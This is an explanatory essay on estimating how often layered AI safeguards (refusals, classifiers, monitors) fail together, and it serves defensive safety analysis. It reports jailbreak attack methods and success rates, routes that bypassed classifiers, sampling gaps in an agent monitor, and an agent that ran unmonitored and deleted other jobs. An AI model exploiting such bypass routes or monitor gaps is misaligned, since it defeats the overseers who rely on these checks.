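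Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two kinds of difficulty go together:

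chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties

If the invented company's classifier missed 2% of every kind of prompt, the covariance would be zero and the original answer of 0.001 would be correct, however much the refusal's failure rate varied. A negative covariance would make the joint failure rate even lower. For example, a classifier that caught every prompt that is hard for the model to refuse, and missed 2.2% of the rest, would let only 0.0002 of requests past both layers. This would result in 0.002 breaches a year, a fifth of the company's estimate.

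Testing can reduce this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. An AI company faces the same trade-off if it trains its model's refusals and its classifier on the same list of newly discovered jailbreaks. Both layers improve, but the attacks that still work will tend to be missing from the list.

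### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

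The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California failed every one of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, even one shared failure would have been unlikely. Yet their correlation is only about 0.59, because the California program also failed 613 other tests. One safeguard can therefore add nothing to another even when the correlation between their failures is well below 1.

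About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. The programmer with the most experience in this kind of work made several of the same mistakes as the others.

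If the invented company's two learned layers failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, they would let through 0.01 of requests and the company would have 0.1 breaches a year. The factor of ten comes from a small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

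### Models of common-cause failure

Engineers at a power plant rarely know how difficulty varies from one demand to the next, so they use simpler models of common-cause failure. They first identify the components that could fail for the same reason. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that are alike in features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A model's refusal and a classifier from the same AI company would probably belong in one group. Both may rely on the same written policy about what counts as harmful and the same collection of known attacks, and the classifier may be a smaller model from the same family as the one it protects.

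In the beta-factor model, a share β of a component's failures come from a shared cause that defeats the other component as well. The remaining failures are independent. Suppose β is 10% for the invented company's classifier:

1. The shared cause defeats both layers on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of requests.
2. That leaves the classifier with 0.018 of its own failures and the refusal with 0.048, which coincide on about 0.0009 of requests.
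3. Together these give 0.0029, or 0.029 breaches a year.

The shared cause alone brings the failure rate to the maximum the company can accept for these two layers. With β at 50%, there would be about 0.1 breaches a year.

For systems with more than two components, the NRC's handbook also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models. These let an analyst assign separate probabilities to a cause that defeats two components and a cause that defeats three. A company that relies on the model's refusal, an input classifier and an output classifier would need this distinction, since a cleverly worded request might get past the first two while the output classifier still flags the harmful answer.

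Analysts use a different method for human operators, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Yang and Park set out to revise in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. If one operator misreads a gauge, a colleague at the same desk is more likely to accept the wrong reading. THERP has five levels of dependence, each giving the chance that a second action fails once the first has failed. Here the first action is the refusal and the second is the classifier's check, whose own failure rate p is 0.02.

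| Dependence | Chance that the second fails | For the classifier | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The company could rule out the two highest levels of dependence if it trusted its own tests. A classifier that misses only 20 requests in 1,000 can miss at most 20 of the 50 that get past the model's refusal, which is 40%. But even low dependence would put the company over its target.

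ONR's cap on groups of low-integrity computer systems gave one breach a year, a more severe result than any of these models gives. Correlation alone can produce no more than 0.2 breaches a year. The rest of the margin allows for errors in the individual failure rates. The NRC warns that analysts can also overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, which may distort safety decisions.

### Seven safeguards around one model

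Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested these ideas on language models in August 2026. They point out that "failing together" can mean three different things:

- **Shared behaviours.** An attacker writes a separate prompt to beat each safeguard. The question is whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- **Shared prompts.** Both safeguards receive the same prompt. The correlation formula applies to this case.
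- **The assembled system.** An attacker works against all the layers at once and can look for a prompt that satisfies every one of them.

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, two safeguards might both be beatable on a request for bomb instructions, but each only by prompts that the other would catch.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two kinds of automated attack using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The first, a genetic search, surrounds each request with stock sentences, then recombines the most successful versions over 30 generations. In the second, a rewriting attack, another language model reads the target's reply and rewords the request. The table gives results for seven safeguards on their main target, Vicuna-7B. The attack columns show the share of attempts that obtained a harmful answer, and the last column shows the share of 100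 harmless requests refused.

| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
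| Middle-layer probe | Reads the activity halfway through | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation vote | Changes random characters in several copies and follows the majority of the answers | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies the request and the answer | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The two attack columns are not directly comparable, because the genetic search tried about 720 prompts per request and the rewriting attack only 24. The smaller number of prompts explains why most of the figures fall from left to right, but not why the guard model's failure rate rose from 0.03 to 0.19. Alotaibi and Ahmed say this rise happened because the guard recognised the stock sentences as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack made the request look harmless.

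If a new style of attack raised the failure rate of the invented company's classifier by the same factor, from 0.02 to about 0.13, the company would have 0.064 breaches a year even with independent layers.

### The controls and the correlations

Two safeguards can seem to share a weakness just because some requests are easy to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the genetic search three times on the model with no safeguard. Successes had an average correlation of 0.62 between pairs of runs. The correlation for a pair of safeguards has to exceed this level before anyone can say that the pairing itself causes shared failures.

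No pair of safeguards clearly failed together. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the correlation between two runs without safeguards, a difference far too small for the experiment to resolve. Pairs with the guard model had correlations near zero, but it blocked almost everything, so there were few failures to correlate.

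The safeguards still tend to fail together, since correlations of 0.5 or 0.6 are high. The experiment shows only that these correlations can be explained without a special link between two safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily the unprotected model complied with each request, 71% of the average correlation disappeared. Most of the dependence therefore came from differences in difficulty between requests, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

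The researchers also checked the language model that graded whether each answer was harmful. It changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls. One researcher then labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the model's verdicts. Using these labels where they existed raised the attack success rates slightly, but still left no pair of safeguards above the control level.

In one comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of them, so both passed on the model's own answers and had a correlation of exactly 1. A company that calculated this correlation without also testing the unprotected model could wrongly conclude that the two safeguards share a weakness.

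### The assembled stack

The genetic search succeeded on 2.3% of the requests with all seven layers, compared with 3.0% with the guard model alone. That difference was too small to show that the other six layers helped. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard and attacked the remaining six layers together.

| Six layers without the guard model | Share of requests breached |
|---|---|
| Predicted from separate tests of each layer | 0.473 |
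| Measured on the assembled system | 0.573 |
| Best single layer | 0.647 |

The prediction is the share of requests on which all six layers had failed when tested separately, so it accounts for shared weaknesses. Multiplying the six failure rates would have given about 0.14, a quarter of the true figure. Each rate includes the model's refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times. The invented company would make this mistake if it measured its classifier's failure rate on a model that was also refusing requests, then multiplied by the refusal rate.

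The six layers together outperformed the best single layer by 0.074, rather than the predicted 0.174. Alotaibi and Ahmed also combined layers into four pairs, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its better layer did alone.

They attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. Random variation between attack runs probably contributes too. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Someone who treated those runs as tests of two layers would predict a drop from 74% to 67%, even though the model had no safeguards. Under either explanation, testing layers separately can make a stack look stronger than it is.

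Extra layers also blocked more harmless requests than expected. Separate tests of the layers predicted that the seven-layer system would refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests, but it refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. On another set of 400 harmless requests, it refused 398. Adding six layers to the guard model raised false refusals in the first set from 26 to 83 and added almost no measurable protection against the genetic search.

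### How far the results reach

Both target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small open models from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters each. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because its weak safety training produces enough failures to measure how they overlap. A figure such as 0.573 is therefore very weak evidence of how often attackers would get past a current commercial system.

On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, the correlations were too unstable to interpret, but the six-layer stack again did worse than predicted. Attackers breached it on 6.3% of requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The rate for its best single layer was 5.3%. The prediction was too low on both models, although each experiment covered only single-message attacks on one set of 100 requests.

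The overlap between safeguards is hardest to measure when they are strong, which is when a company making a safety case most needs to know it. If a model's refusals and a classifier each fail once in 10,000 attacks, estimating the correlation between their failures would take a very large test.

### Measurements on recent models

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides evidence from much newer models. In this October 2026 test, the safeguards judged 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which they should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The others were language models acting as judges, including GPT-5.5 and recent versions of Claude.

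The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the Claude judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% that both did miss. Two Claude judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if they were independent, but both missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many.

Judges from different companies still tended to fail together. When Yang counted passing an action to a human as a miss, the misses of an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge had a correlation of about 0.5. Across all six pairs of the main judges, the correlations on that measure were between 0.33 and 0.60, while the correlations between the rules and a judge were close to zero.

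Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.86 and 2.09. If the invented company's refusal and classifier behaved like the two judges, both would fail on 0.7% to 1.5% of requests, causing 0.07 to 0.15 breaches a year.

This does not prove that rules and learned safeguards fail independently. Yang found no correlation between them but could not rule one out, and no attacker was adapting to either. On 598 risky commands collected by another team, the rules and the judges did tend to fail on the same commands, though this tendency was weaker than among the judges themselves. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems. Unlike the invented company's permission check, the rules look for patterns in text,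 so an attacker can reword a command to avoid them.

Yang's results also show that improving one safeguard's score may not make the combined system stop more attacks. Additional rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A company that reported only the improved score would be claiming credit for newly stopping attacks that it already stopped.

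The prompts that get past trained refusals overlap only partly between models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares seven open models on about 6,000 prompts. About 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful answer from at least one model, and 3.5% of those, or about 18 prompts, got one from all seven. That is far more than independent failures would produce. Even if each model had failed on 8.5% of prompts, all seven would be expected to fail together on only about 3 in 100 million.

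Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. The tests used general questions rather than attacks, and choosing the same wrong answer differs slightly from failing on the same question. The finding still counts against assuming that better models will fail more independently than worse ones.

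A safeguard that reads the protected model's internal activity is more obviously linked to the model's refusals. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), such monitors do no better than the model's behaviour at the same false alarm rate. In one example, a user asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B wrongly refuses, and a monitor reading its activity after the prompt wrongly flags the request too. If the invented company added this kind of monitor as a third layer, it would have little reason to multiply by the monitor's failure rate as well.

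### Shared weaknesses in safety training

Several safeguards can fail at once because of a jailbreak or a fault in the training methods themselves. Dung and Mai (2025) examined the second possibility in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* by comparing seven methods for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them.

The most common methods did badly in this comparison. Dung and Mai looked at training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

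- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in its development to pretend to be safe.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Checking an answer turns out to be almost as hard as producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

Some methods complemented each other better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This might expose a model that is pretending to be safe. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and may avoid several problems that debate does not. Of the seven conditions, only bad generalisation from training threatened both methods.

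Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about each method, and they call their analysis exploratory. They give no correlation for the invented company's formula. But developers train refusals with human or AI feedback, so the analysis is relevant to what counts as a separate layer. A company that uses both kinds of feedback should hesitate to count them as two barriers. It should also ask whether the model behind its classifier had the same training. If one fault in that training disabled both the refusal and the classifier, they would fail on all 1,000 requests, leaving only the permission check.

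### What a correlated layer still stops

People who want to count refusals can accept all of this evidence and still defend layering safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that correlation shrinks the gain from another layer "without removing it". A second layer helps whenever it blocks something that the first lets through.

At a correlation of 0.3, the invented company's classifier stops about 40 of the 50 requests that get past the refusal. Removing the classifier would raise breaches from 0.10 to 0.5 a year, and removing the refusal would raise them to 0.2. The refusal therefore reduces breaches by a factor of about 2 instead of 20, and the classifier by a factor of about 5 instead of 50. Both reductions are worth having, and the company would be wrong only if it claimed the larger factors.

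The company can measure this effect without estimating a correlation, by finding what share of the attacks that beat the refusal also beat the classifier. To meet the company's target, that share must be no more than 4%. The original test is almost useless for this because only 5 attacks got past the refusal. Even if the classifier caught all 5, its true failure rate on such attacks could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. To support the 4% figure at the same confidence level, the classifier would have to catch 74 such attacks in a row. If 1 in 20 attacks gets past the refusal, testers would need to try about 1,480 attacks to find that many.

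They would also have to look for those attacks with both layers switched on. Researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines by breaking each stage in turn, and an attacker who has already beaten the refusal can put the remaining effort into the classifier.

A direct test is practical because the company needs a joint failure rate of only 1 in 500 from its learned layers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. A chatbot that could help cause a catastrophe may need a rate that low. If so, multiplying the measured failure rates of its safeguards would only hide the lack of evidence that they fail independently.

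## Are safeguards switched on, and do they stay effective?

To measure how often its classifier catches what the refusal misses, the invented company would run about 1,480 attacks with both layers switched on. The result would not apply when the classifier is down. Engineers who carry out a PRA therefore separately estimate a barrier's unavailability, which is the share of time, or of demands, for which the barrier is not working at all.

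### Time out of service

A standby pump at a power plant may be in pieces for maintenance when an accident begins. A technician may have bypassed it during a test and forgotten to reconnect it. It may also have a fault that nobody knows about, because a pump that runs only in emergencies gives no sign of being broken. Engineers look for hidden faults by starting the pump at regular intervals, which they call a proof test. A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval:

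unavailability ≈ ½ × faults per year × years between tests + share of time in maintenance + share of time bypassed

A classifier can also stop working without anyone noticing. Nearly all of the invented company's customers are honest, and at most they would notice that the agent blocked fewer of their requests. Suppose a settings mistake switches off the classifier once a year on average, and the company restores it as soon as a test reveals the problem.

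| Time between tests | Share of time off | Classifier's average failure rate | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.14% | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| One week | 1% | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| One month | 4.2% | 0.061 | 0.03 |
| Three months | About 12% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

To meet its target of fewer than 0.02 breaches a year, the company has to test at least every two weeks. Even this schedule is too optimistic for a mistake made on launch day, because the mistake lasts for the whole first interval between tests instead of half of it.

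A bypass can also affect part of the traffic all the time. If 1% of requests reach the model through an old mobile app that never calls the classifier, the classifier's average failure rate is:

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0298

That gives about 0.015 breaches a year, which still meets the target. But this average is only right if attackers use the old app no more than anyone else does. An attacker who finds the app faces only one learned layer, the refusal, which fails on 5% of attacks. If all 1,000 hostile requests came through the app, the company would have 0.5 breaches a year, and as few as 21 would be enough for it to miss its target.

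### Eleven months without a classifier

The best-documented case of an unguarded route comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic introduced blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they checked nothing on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model, while the rest could only rate a fixed set of answers.

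The cause was a request marker, or flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so exchanges with the flag never reached any of the company's review systems. Someone later had to go back to the raw transcripts to find them.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for people seeking known types of chemical or biological weapon. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

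Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, in its view, a weapons project needs advice over weeks or months.

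The sample included only 30 red-teaming transcripts, though this group matters because an attacker might have applied for a red-teaming job. If those 30 came from the 378 that the model flagged, up to 34 of the 378 could be worrying, at 95% confidence, even though none of the 30 was.

The clean result is also weak evidence of how dangerous such a gap is. If one person in a million wants to build a biological weapon, a random sample of 50,000 people has only about a 5% chance of including even one. Anthropic would then probably have found no misuse even without classifiers.

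In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered what would happen if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions. It said it would treat such a period as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available, and it expected these periods to be rare. The contractors had the equivalent of a jailbreak against the classifiers every day for eleven months.

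The 2025 report also described regular tests to check that safeguards worked consistently across "product surfaces", the different ways of reaching a model. These tests could cover only the surfaces that someone had thought to list. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a section on how often universal jailbreaks were available and how the company fixed them. Anthropic later acknowledged that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although those platforms offered a way around its classifiers.

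Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low". The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that neither term has a strict definition, so nobody can tell how much the estimate moved. Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which thezvi thinks is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi would consider it quite likely that they had literally gone around them, without needing a jailbreak.

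Anthropic's other disclosures support that concern. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The Next Web reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block biology content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Separately, thezvi describes how filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data failed unnoticed for several generations of models.

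People can bypass deterministic controls too. thezvi recounts how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not monitoring the employee's AI use, and because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident.

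The invented company's permission check has a 1% chance of a flaw, but that figure applies only when the check is running. If an employee started a copy of the agent without it, and all 1,000 hostile requests reached that copy, the company would have one breach a year instead of 0.01. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most of its other internal uses of advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

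### New jailbreaks and patching times

A safeguard can also weaken while it is running, most obviously when someone finds a new jailbreak. According to Anthropic's 2025 plan, staff can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, but if an attack reveals a fundamental weakness, the company may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

These times provide a check on Anthropic's estimate that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If each jailbreak lasts five days, the estimate holds only if there are no more than about 7 to 15 of them a year. A single jailbreak that took three months to fix would exceed the estimate, because it would be available for 25% of the year.

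The invented company can tolerate much less. A public jailbreak that defeats only its classifier would put the company over its target after a little more than a week. One that also defeats the refusal would do so after nine hours. Clymer and colleagues' one-month deadline was short enough in their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, but it would be far too long here. The company would expect about 0.8 breaches in a year with one such month, more than 40 times its target.

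Patching time also excludes the days before the developer learns of a jailbreak. Developers can find public jailbreaks relatively easily, but an attacker who keeps one private may be able to use it for much longer than it takes to patch.

Anthropic expects its safeguards to become stronger over time, because training a classifier against one type of jailbreak can also protect it against entirely different types. If they do become stronger, a failure rate measured at launch would overstate the later risk, but a developer would have to repeat the test to confirm this.

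### New models and adjusted boundaries

A refusal rate applies only to the version of the model on which it was measured. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used examples meant to teach it to report its own bad behaviour, but because of a bug they also taught it to behave badly. According to Anthropic's account, which thezvi quotes, the model was then about twice as susceptible to one kind of attack as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable stage. In this attack, someone supplies harmful text as though the model had already written it. Anthropic found the bug and restarted training from a point before it.

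A mistake like this could easily reach customers if a company updated its model without repeating its tests. If an update doubled the failure rate of refusal in the invented company's model from 0.05 to 0.10, the company would have 0.02 breaches a year and would no longer meet its objective.

Developers also deliberately change a safeguard's strength by moving the boundary at which a classifier blocks a request. After a suspension in mid-2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 worldwide and then explained its approach to cybersecurity in a post. The post describes the four categories into which the classifiers sort requests. It does not give a cause for the suspension, so it is not evidence that a safeguard had failed.

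| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a software flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging or fixing a known flaw | Allow |

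Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and it calls these requests a safety margin. When the margin is wide, only requests that look clearly safe get through, so an attacker has to disguise a harmful request better. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which led to more false refusals for honest users.

Anthropic relaxed its biology classifiers in August 2026. It says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could be used for harm, but it did not publish the share of attacks that got through before and after the change. A relaxed classifier may not let more attacks through if it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but only comparing those shares would show this. Until a developer has made that comparison, its safety case should not rely on a failure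 rate from the old setting.

### When a blocked request goes to a weaker model

When one of the biology classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5 rather than refusing it outright (Anthropic calls this a fallback). Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so it cannot give a malicious user as much help. A user with an innocent question still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less damage and the developer can set a wider safety margin.

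When Fable 5 launched, its cybersecurity classifiers switched requests they flagged to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5, which came from the same training, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits. So the classifiers removed most of the new model's advantage, at least when nobody was trying to get past them.

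A safety argument that credits a fallback has to count the harm that the weaker model can still do:

harm per attack = share missed × harm from the strong model + share caught × harm from the weaker model

Suppose a harmful answer from the strong model does 100 units of damage and one from the weaker model does 5. The classifier misses 2% of attacks, so the strong model contributes an average of 2 units of damage per attack. If the weaker model answered the 98% that the classifier catches, it would contribute 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 units, more than twice as much. If it refused all but 5% of them, it would contribute about 0.25.

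The damage from a caught request also grows whenever the developer replaces the fallback model with a more capable one. The classifier's measured failure rate would stay the same, so a safety case based only on this rate would not reflect the added damage.

A fallback of this kind would not help the invented company, because even a much weaker model can look up a customer's record and send it to a stranger. The company should instead send blocked requests to a model with no access to the records, which could still answer questions about opening hours or returns.

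### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A count of successful jailbreaks treats them all as equally serious, whether they produce a well-known piece of code or let anyone break into a hospital's computers. In the post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

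| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker well beyond existing tools, for example by speeding up the work of an expert |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | It is already public or easy to find |

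The first two axes describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the others describe how quickly it could become a real problem. If the jailbreak gives no capability gain, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the initial severity level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer cannot quickly fix the weakness.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score, from zero while a trusted tester keeps it confidential to the full score once it appears on a public forum.

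Each level is "several times more serious than the last", which makes the levels useful for comparing safeguards, but Anthropic does not give an exact factor. Suppose testers find 20 low-severity jailbreaks in one safeguard and a single critical one in another. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, the critical jailbreak counts as much as 27 low ones, and the two safeguards are about equally bad. If the factor is ten, it counts as much as 1,000 low ones, and the second safeguard is 50 times worse. A developer would need to choose and justify a factor before using the levels in a risk calculation.

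The scale also covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks, so it would not apply to the contractor gap, which involved biology and let contractors avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak. But two of the scale's axes would describe the gap well. The gap was broad, because it removed the classifiers for every question, and it took no skill to exploit.

### Checks that would justify continued credit

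Proof tests carry over to AI fairly easily. Each day, the invented company could send a few known attacks through every route from ordinary customer accounts, and check that the classifier blocks them and records each block. The test accounts must not carry a special flag, or the tests will follow a different path from real traffic. A few attacks that the classifier reliably blocks are enough to show whether it is on.

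Detecting that the classifier has become weaker takes more work. The company would need 400 to 500 test attacks to have a good chance of detecting a rise in its failure rate from 0.02 to 0.04. It should repeat the test after every change to the model, the classifier or the boundary, using both old and new attacks.

A proof test covers only the routes that the company knows about. The company can find the others by comparing the number of answers the model produced, taken from computing or billing records, with the number the classifier checked. If the model produced 1,000,000 answers and the classifier checked 990,000, then 1% of the traffic is unguarded. The comparison doesn't require anyone to recognise a harmful conversation. At Anthropic, it would have shown millions of exchanges with no classifier result, provided that the count of exchanges came from a system that the flag did not affect.

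The company can also use the results of an audit to estimate what it has missed. If it has checked 10 of its 20 routes and found one without a classifier, it should expect about one more among the other 10.

Some safeguards are designed to check only a sample of traffic. One of Anthropic's internal monitors, as thezvi describes it, covers a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions by agents in the most common coding tools. If the sampling is random and independent, and an agent takes ten such actions, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be checked. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. This monitor would not catch an agent that acted only in those gaps.

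Outside reviewers could also audit coverage. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but had not, according to The Next Web. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for errors and omissions in the report's assessment of misaligned models. In 24 minutes, Mythos 5 found that a mechanism for excluding data from training, on which the assessment relied, had failed repeatedly. It also noted that it had a conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

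Making an unchecked answer impossible is better still. The classifier's judgement is learned, but ordinary software can check whether the classifier has run. The invented company could therefore add a rule that blocks any answer without a classifier result. If the classifier went down, customers would get an error message instead of an unchecked answer. The rule would need its own proof tests, because someone could switch it off with a flag too.

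The company should also decide in advance when it will stop giving the classifier credit. Its arithmetic suggests these conditions:

- The last successful proof test is more than two weeks old.
- An audit finds a route without the classifier. The company then assumes that every attacker will use this route until it is closed.
- The company changes the model, the classifier or the boundary and has not repeated the tests.
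- Public jailbreaks have defeated the classifier for more than seven days in the past year.

Withdrawing credit means setting the classifier's failure probability to 1, which raises the expected number of breaches to 0.5 a year. The company would then have to cut off the agent's access to customer records until the classifier passed a new test. Anthropic's 2025 plan allowed 30 days to investigate and correct a serious change. At the invented company, 30 days without a classifier would add about 0.04 expected breaches, twice the number it accepts in a year.
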